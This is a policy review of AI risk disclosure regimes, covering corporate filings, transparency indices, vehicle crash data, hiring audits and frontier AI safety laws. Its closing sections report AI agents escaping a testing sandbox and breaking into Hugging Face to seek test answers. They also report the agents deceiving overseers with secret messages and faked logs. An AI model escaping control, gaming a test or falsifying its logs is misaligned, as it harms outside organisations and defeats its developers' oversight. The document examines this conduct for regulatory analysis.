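The topics at the top of the list are the ones most likely to cost the company money. A topic counted if a company mentioned it at all, and many companies named a risk such as bias without saying how likely or serious it was. Almost all the information about effects on people and society was narrative rather than numerical. Some companies test individual models for dangerous behaviour, but they published the results separately from their formal reports. An investor or campaigner could therefore learn from the formal reports that a company said it took AI safety seriously, but not whether this year's model was safer than last year's.

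In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied a broader sample, using 539 annual reports, sustainability reports, ethics policies and other documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no risk from AI. For the top 1,000, they estimated the share at 62%, plus or minus about eight percentage points.

The number of companies that acknowledged a harm had no clear relation to how severe 272 surveyed experts on AI risk expected it to be. Companies acknowledged discrimination most often, at 41% of the top 100. None of the top 100 acknowledged that AI might concentrate power, or that competition might push developers to release unsafe systems, though the experts ranked both among the most severe risks. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and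 only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against its users' or designers' intentions.

These results complicate the materiality argument, which holds that companies leave social harms out of SEC filings only because those filings are for investors. If that were so, the harms should appear in sustainability reports and ethics policies, but they mostly don't. Twelve of the top 100 mentioned disinformation, more than the securities filings would suggest, but the concentration of power was as absent from these documents as from the filings.

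A rule based on impact materiality might not be enough by itself. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that none of the ten topics in the EU's sustainability standards is specifically about AI. A company that never thinks of its search engine or chatbot as affecting a society's information may not consider that harm when it decides what is material. A law that named the harm would at least force the company to address it.

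Each review covers a single point in time, so neither can show whether disclosure is improving. They also can't distinguish companies that manage their risks without disclosing it from companies that ignore them. In Saeri and colleagues' sample, 71 of the top 100 companies described some kind of safeguard, but they rarely said which risk it was for.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to follow AI developers over several years. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each developer's public disclosures using 100 questions on topics such as its training data, its safety tests and how people use its flagship model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. IBM came first with 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney came last with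 14 each.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | How the team scored them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information, original questions |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own submissions, same questions |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Submissions from some companies, revised questions |

The methods changed in both years, so neither the rise in the average score in 2024 nor its fall in 2025 is a clean comparison. In 2024 the team asked companies to submit reports, which gave them an easy way to publish information they had never published before. This accounts for much of the improvement. In 2025 the team changed the questions for the first time, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes, and scored several companies that had not taken part before, including xAI and DeepSeek. The average may have fallen because the new questions were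 harder or because the added companies scored lower.

Comparing individual companies' scores removes the second problem but not the first. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral lost 37 points and OpenAI lost 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six. Harder questions alone would probably have lowered the scores more evenly. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, when the team had to gather the information itself, which may explain part of its fall. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model's training in 2024 but not in 2025. Transparency therefore probably declined at some companies, though by less than the 17-point drop in the average suggests.

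The index is a useful test of public ranking by researchers without legal backing. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, peer comparison sets a minimum level of disclosure, but a rather low one.

Like the other studies, the index is limited as a measure of harm, because a developer earns a point for publishing its carbon emissions however large they are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that reports of AI incidents increased while transparency declined, but this doesn't mean that one caused the other. The number of people using AI also grew, as did the number looking for incidents.

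### Carbon targets and growing data centres

AI21's figures from 2024 show how wide a range a company can publish. The company reported that training used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy and produced 2 to 300 tonnes of emissions. The highest emissions figure is 150 times the lowest, although the highest energy figure is only a third above the lowest. The most likely reason is that a company can count either the average emissions of the local electricity grid or the emissions of the electricity it has contracts for, which may be close to zero if it buys wind or solar power.

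Google and Microsoft are much better sources on carbon, because they have published company-wide totals for years. Before the boom in generative AI, both set ambitious targets for 2030. Google aims to halve its emissions from their 2019 level. Microsoft aims to cut its emissions by more than half and to remove more carbon from the air than it still emits. In their 2025 environmental reports, Google reported 2024 emissions 51% above the 2019 level, and Microsoft reported emissions for the 2024 financial year about 23% above the 2020 level. Both named the expansion of data centres as an important reason.

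These figures show that publishing a target and reporting against it every year did not keep either company on track to meet it. Disclosure may still have reduced their emissions, but nobody knows how much they would have emitted without it. Suppose new data centres would have raised a company's emissions from 100 to 150 units, and disclosure cut that total by 8%, about the effect Downar and colleagues found for the UK's carbon rule. The company would then report 138 units. Readers might well conclude from the 38% rise that disclosure had failed, although it had prevented 12 units of emissions.

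Some evidence suggests that the companies restrained their emissions. Microsoft's energy use rose by 168% while its emissions rose by 23%. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, but Google reported that the emissions from that energy fell by 12%. Both companies bought clean power, which is one reason their emissions did not rise in line with their energy use.

It is harder to tell how much of this is a real effect. A contract that pays for a wind farm nobody would otherwise have built reduces emissions. If the company only buys the right to claim an existing wind farm's electricity, just its reported emissions fall. The totals don't separate the two cases. Disclosure also may not be the reason for the purchases, since a company might sign such contracts to lock in a price or please its customers.

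Google also changed what its headline figure covers. Its 2024 report gave total emissions of 14.3 million tonnes for the previous year. A year later it gave 11.5 million tonnes, using a new measure that leaves out some indirect emissions. Google explained the change openly, but anyone who compared the two figures without checking what they covered would think emissions had fallen by a fifth. Google's own like-for-like comparison showed a rise of 11%.

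Researchers would need a comparison group to find out whether disclosure restrains data centres, and two companies that both chose to publish can't provide one. Data on individual sites would be more useful. If a law made operators publish the electricity use and local emissions of every data centre above a certain size, researchers could compare sites just above the threshold with sites just below it. They would also have to check whether operators had started building smaller sites to stay below the threshold.

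## Mandated records for automated vehicles, hiring tools and online platforms

For years, the law has required companies in a few fields to report specific figures about their AI. California has collected yearly data on self-driving test cars since 2014, and the US government has collected crash reports since 2021. In 2023, reporting rules took effect for hiring software in New York City and for large online platforms in the EU. The effect of these rules on harm is harder to estimate than it was for mines or power plants, because independent counts of the harm rarely exist for the period before a rule or for companies it doesn't cover. But there are now enough figures to see what companies counted and whether anyone acted on it.

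### Disengagements in California

Until 2026, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report their mileage and every "disengagement". The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a switch out of self-driving mode because the system detected a failure or because safety required the test driver to take over. Readers could easily rank companies by disengagements per mile, since a lower rate seems to indicate a better car.

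The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the figures, warned against doing so. The reports left out simulations and tests on private roads or in other states, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). A company could therefore fix its software's early errors in Arizona, where they would not be included in the reports, before testing it in California. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that companies also chose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies.

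Suppose a car needs one takeover per 1,000 miles in a city and one per 10,000 miles on a motorway, and its developer moves most of the testing to motorways.

| | City miles | Motorway miles | Disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80,000 | 20,000 | 82 |
| Second year | 20,000 | 80,000 | 28 |

The rate falls by two thirds although the software is the same. The developer has probably also learned less in the second year, since the miles were easier.

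Companies could also improve the figure by counting differently. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some left out takeovers by the driver that they considered unnecessary. Official accounts of the rule differ on what it covers. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes it as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is much broader than the definition in the Assembly's paper. *Safety Case Templates* adds that the rate may fall simply because drivers come to trust the car. A driver who waits longer before taking over improves the figure but makes the test more dangerous.

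The duty also applied only to testing. Once a company had a permit for commercial service, its cars could carry paying passengers, and it did not have to report disengagements in that service.

There is little sign that the figures led to any DMV decision. By June 2026 it had taken action against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, and both lost permits after crashes. In Cruise's case, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked the permit after claims that Cruise had paused a video of the crash before the dragging.

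In April 2026 California dropped disengagement reports, which the DMV said had not provided meaningful safety insights. It is phasing in the new rules, under which companies must report other events:

| Event | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably, and the test driver takes over |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a live traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it away |
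| Hard braking (tests only) | A sharp loss of speed, above set values, on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph |
| Crash | Any crash that the federal reporting order covers |

Companies must also report their total mileage in both testing and commercial service. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet, area or hours in response to a problem, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit. Both changes make it easier to act on the figures.

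The count of system failures is narrower than the old count of disengagements, and commenters on the draft rules had asked for it as a replacement. Their request was reasonable, because penalising cautious takeovers may discourage them. But a company still has to decide whether the driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution. If it reports 100 disengagements one year and 20 system failures the next, its cars may be no safer.

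The definition of an immobilisation could also exclude a well-known failure. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. According to the Assembly's paper, the cars eventually completed their trips. However long a car had blocked the road, if it then drove on without anyone retrieving it or taking the controls, its stop wouldn't count as an immobilisation.

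### Federal crash reports

Crashes are harder to exclude from reporting through narrow definitions. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting. The order requires named companies, now 106, to report certain crashes if an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. It covers self-driving cars and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

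NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current rules, which took effect in June 2025.

| Type of crash | Self-driving car | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or the crash involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report on this ground alone |
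| Lesser property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000 or the car hit something or crashed alone | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The previous version of the order covered every crash of a self-driving car, and Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Reported crashes could therefore have fallen in mid-2025 even if the number of actual crashes had not changed. That version also made companies confirm each month that they had nothing to report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* lists dropping this requirement among the ways the agency cut paperwork. But having to confirm that there were no crashes at least makes someone responsible for checking. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation.

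The order leaves companies less discretion than the disengagement rule did. A car that causes a collision without touching anything still counts as part of the crash, and companies must report even unverified allegations. But companies can report only the crashes they hear about. A robotaxi operator monitors its own fleet, while a carmaker may never learn that a customer crashed with Level 2 switched on, especially if the car doesn't send data back. A carmaker that detects more of its crashes will then seem to have more dangerous cars. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the 2025 version did not meaningfully address underreporting. NHTSA checks the reports against police records, news stories and consumer complaints, but has declined to require independent verification, which it says would delay the reports and add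 to the burden.

The biggest gap in the data for outside researchers is mileage. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains that they can't calculate a crash rate without it. In 2026, NHTSA refused to add mileage to the order. The agency calls the order an early-warning system for defects, not a scorecard, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That fairly describes what the agency needs, but the public still depends on the companies for mileage data.

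*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, shows what researchers do instead. It counts 648 crashes that Waymo reported between June 2025 and April 2026 in four metropolitan areas, and estimates the miles from milestones that Waymo had published. Dividing one by the other gives these rates:

| Area | Reported crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
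|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

A company that drove only in Phoenix would look more than twice as safe as one that drove only in San Francisco, even if both used Waymo's cars. The rate for Austin is probably too high, because the paper divides recent miles between areas by their shares of all the miles Waymo has ever driven, which undercounts recent miles in newer markets such as Austin. The crashes are also of many kinds, and other drivers caused some of them.

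NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, after removing personal details and information that companies claim is confidential business information. It limits what companies can claim as confidential and sees the full reports itself, so the redactions hamper researchers and competitors more than its own investigators.

The reports do seem to lead to decisions at NHTSA. The agency says the Level 2 reports have informed many investigations. Investigations of self-driving cars have also ended in recalls. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign just after its system shut down. NHTSA traced the shutdown to tiny rounding errors in the software, and the company recalled three vehicles. In 2023 the agency investigated Cruise's cars for braking too hard, which had led other drivers to run into them. It closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

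Official scrutiny produced these effects, but it is unclear whether compulsory reporting contributed. Complaints prompted the Cruise investigation, and Pony.ai had corrected its code before the recall. To isolate the effect of the reports, researchers would have to show which defects NHTSA would have missed or found later without them.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The main metric is the impact ratio. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

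For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these disclosures on the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, including audits the students had missed that two employers later pointed out. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

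The figures don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer that doesn't use such a tool has nothing to audit. An employer that does use one is covered only if it relies on the tool alone, gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software could therefore differ in whether they need an audit, and each decides this for itself. Some notices may also have gone to applicants by email, where the students couldn't see them. As a result, outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

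One of the employers said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. The change helped applicants only if the employer's human recruiters are less biased than the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to test that.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a bad result could be safer hiding it, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A law meant to expose bias would then mostly produce reports from employers whose audits found little of it.

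In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count toward the 53%. So some employers did publish unflattering figures.

Readers may learn little even from those figures about the employer that posted them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and use artificial test data if there is too little real data. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants random scores, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants.

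In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

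The law's audits also have no central archive, so nobody can reliably tell whether the tools are becoming fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers or auditors had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the first two years and called the city's system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department in charge. The department had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

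*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) says that the department took those 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had published something, and companies that ignored the law completely weren't on the lists. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it had hardly looked for them. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

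### Moderation records in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced far more data. When an online platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, it must give the user a "statement of reasons". Since September 2023 the European Commission has collected these statements in a public database. The duty first covered platforms with more than 45 million EU users and extended to smaller ones in February 2024. Platforms must also publish regular summary reports that include the number of user complaints and the error rate of automated moderation (*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, 2023).

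Each platform reports the same activity in both its database entries and its summary reports, so researchers can compare the two. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) did this for the largest social media platforms and found many inconsistencies. *Automated Transparency* (2024) concludes that the database has brought some gains but compliance is problematic because platforms have so much discretion over what they enter. The Commission responded to such problems by introducing common templates for the summary reports from July 2025. The first reports in the new format cover the second half of that year, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026).

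If the two accounts agreed, that would show only that the platform reported consistently. To check whether the entries match what the platform did, someone outside the company would have to follow a sample of posts, see which ones disappeared, and look for the corresponding statements.

Even perfect entries would measure harm poorly, because they count platforms' actions against harmful content rather than how much of it users saw. Suppose users post 1,000 fraudulent ads one year and a platform removes 300. The next year they post 2,000 and it removes 600. The database would show twice as many removals, but the number of fraudulent ads left up would also have doubled, from 700 to 1,400. A random sample of what users see would give a better estimate of their exposure.

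The largest platforms must also assess each year whether their services contribute to risks such as illegal content or harm to children, and publish a report explaining what they are doing about them. These reports can cover harms that the moderation database doesn't record. But they are mostly narrative, and each platform chooses how to measure a risk, so readers can't easily tell whether the risk fell. An outside auditor checks compliance, but the platform pays for the audit, much as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

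### A repeat test of facial analysis

The clearest before-and-after improvement in this field followed a test that no law required. In 2018 the Gender Shades study measured how often commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misjudged a person's sex from a photograph. The researchers named the companies and gave them the results. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) then tested new versions of the companies' software on the same photographs.

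| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Errors for lighter-skinned men were below 1% in both tests, so nearly all of the fall came from a smaller gap between the groups. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the first test.

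Outsiders chose the photographs and counted the errors, so the companies couldn't improve their results by redefining an error or deciding that the test didn't apply to them. New York's employers had some freedom to do both. In the photograph test, the public could also see immediately which company did worst.

Raji and Buolamwini compared the three companies with Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named. In August 2018, Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%. This fits the idea that publicity caused the named companies to improve, but they weren't chosen at random. The study also has no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so it can't show whether they had been improving too, and IBM's 17% was not very far below Kairos's rate. Still, all three named companies improved most for the group on which the first test had found them weakest,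 which would be unlikely if publicity had played no part.

It is less certain how far the improvement extended beyond the test. The companies knew which photographs the researchers had used and could have tuned their software to similar ones, which would be a case of Goodhart's law. A retest with new photographs would have been better evidence. The repair was also fairly cheap, since a company could retrain its software without withdrawing a product. And a lower error rate doesn't always mean less harm. If a government uses facial analysis to track a minority, more accurate software may leave that minority worse off.

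## The first year of safety reporting laws for frontier AI

Frontier developers have been under safety reporting laws for less time than carmakers or online platforms. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect a year later. These laws have produced almost no public figures yet, so there is no equivalent of the crash data to analyse. But in one well-documented case, OpenAI's models hacked another company, and California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they work in the second half of 2026, though the law is only one of several possible reasons.

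### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| What the developer must produce | Which developers | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
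| Safety framework | Large | Review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report on each new model | All (large ones add summaries of their risk assessments) | By the time of release | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office |
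| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | Within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |

The framework must explain how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

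Under SB 53, each company decides for itself at what point a model becomes dangerous, but it must follow its own framework. The major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, and the law made it possible to fine them for breaking their own rules.

That also gives a company a reason to promise less. It may revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a non-profit that grades AI companies found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain red lines. Nobody has shown that SB 53 contributed to this, and competition is at least as likely an explanation.

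An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the model was in internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, through the portal described in the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but they can't obtain companies' reports. From January 2027, Cal OES will release anonymised annual summaries, as National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains.

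A large developer that fails to report, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, each penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the law provides no penalty if they don't.

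Amendments weakened the original bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, made assessments of internal-use risk confidential, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both states copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, but the laws differ on reporting deadlines, who receives the reports, and penalties.

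| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 (enforceable since August 2026) |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
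| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of yearly sales |

The deadlines also start at different points. In California, the 15 days start when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A company still investigating whether its model deceived anyone can therefore wait longer to report in California.

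New York's new office can also make rules and demand further reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But unlike the other two state laws, New York's doesn't protect whistleblowers. This is a serious omission, because an employee may be the only person who can tell the state about an incident the company has decided not to report.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

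The Illinois audit covers the law's provisions on frameworks and transparency, but not the separate duty to report incidents. An auditor would therefore check incident reporting only as far as the company has made promises about it in its own framework. Still, Illinois will accept a federal law as a substitute only if that law also requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

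The EU's AI Act covers many more incidents. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires developers of the most capable models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

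A voluntary code of practice sets out detailed reporting rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists its deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the code must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and analyse the root cause of each one. They send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The duty to search could increase the share of incidents that companies detect, whereas the state laws largely leave detection up to the company.

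The EU can also impose much larger fines than California. It could fine a company $600 million on yearly sales of $20 billion, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

Incident reports go to officials under all of these laws. As with the confidential audits in Gujarat, those officials' willingness to act may matter more than whether reports are due in three days or 15.

### The Hugging Face breach

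On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from its own models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

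*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether state law would require a report of this incident. Only California's law was in force, but the three states use the same four-category definition of a critical safety incident.

The first category is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or their theft or modification, if this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so it doesn't apply. Even the theft of a company's best model would fall outside this category unless someone was killed or injured.

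The second category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The breach was an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded control, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. But the breach caused far less than $1 billion in damage and no casualties.

The third category, loss of control of a model, fits what happened quite well, but it also requires death or bodily injury, so it doesn't apply either.

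The fourth category requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena found each of these conditions uncertain.

In July, it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A report in late August by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, found that they had. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. These findings make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive.

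The law's exception for tests probably doesn't apply. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but its text excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and as far as anyone knows it hadn't planned for them to attack a real company.

Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the breach caused limited financial harm and fell far short of mass injury. One can reasonably argue that it was met, since models that can escape and attack a company unaided seem more dangerous than models that can't. The law sets no threshold for a "material" increase in risk. A company may also need a long investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive or the risk had risen, although reports are meant to start such investigations.

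California's officials were more definite. Before METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is sensible for an ordinary phishing attack on an AI company's staff, but the company's own models carried out this attack.

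At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't find out, just as they can't tell which employers break New York City's hiring law.

### Voluntary disclosure and official investigations

The public learned about the breach because both companies chose to disclose it. But Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it first, so OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood investigate, but only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

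Voluntary disclosure was incomplete. Anthropic and Meta described similar incidents soon afterwards, but the public learned only from Reuters that OpenAI was connected to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local writes that SB 53 didn't cover these cases either. California's first annual summary could therefore show no critical safety incidents for a year in which the public knew of at least four cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems.

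The breach still had legal consequences. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. The EU's AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked both companies for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. By 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

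In Europe, by contrast, the code of practice counts a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is hurt. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this kind of testing at all. Some argue that its research exemption applies.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would fit that description.

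In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes a software executive who thinks the stricter rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find compliance harder to afford. That may well be part of OpenAI's motive, but it isn't a reason to reject the proposal, because a legislature could limit the duty to large developers, as SB 53 already does with several other duties. OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, which left little time to act on it.

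### What changed inside the companies

OpenAI made its first large changes in conduct in August, whatever the cause. It paused some internal work on its Astra model, which had reached what the company considers a critical level of hacking ability. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

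SB 53 could have contributed to the pauses. The law prohibits companies from ignoring their published frameworks, including any requirement for stronger controls at some level of danger. If OpenAI's critical level was part of its framework, its lawyers had a new argument for a pause. But the company had set such levels before the law existed, and the pauses came within weeks of a humiliating breach. The breach better explains the timing, and existing policy better explains the form the response took.

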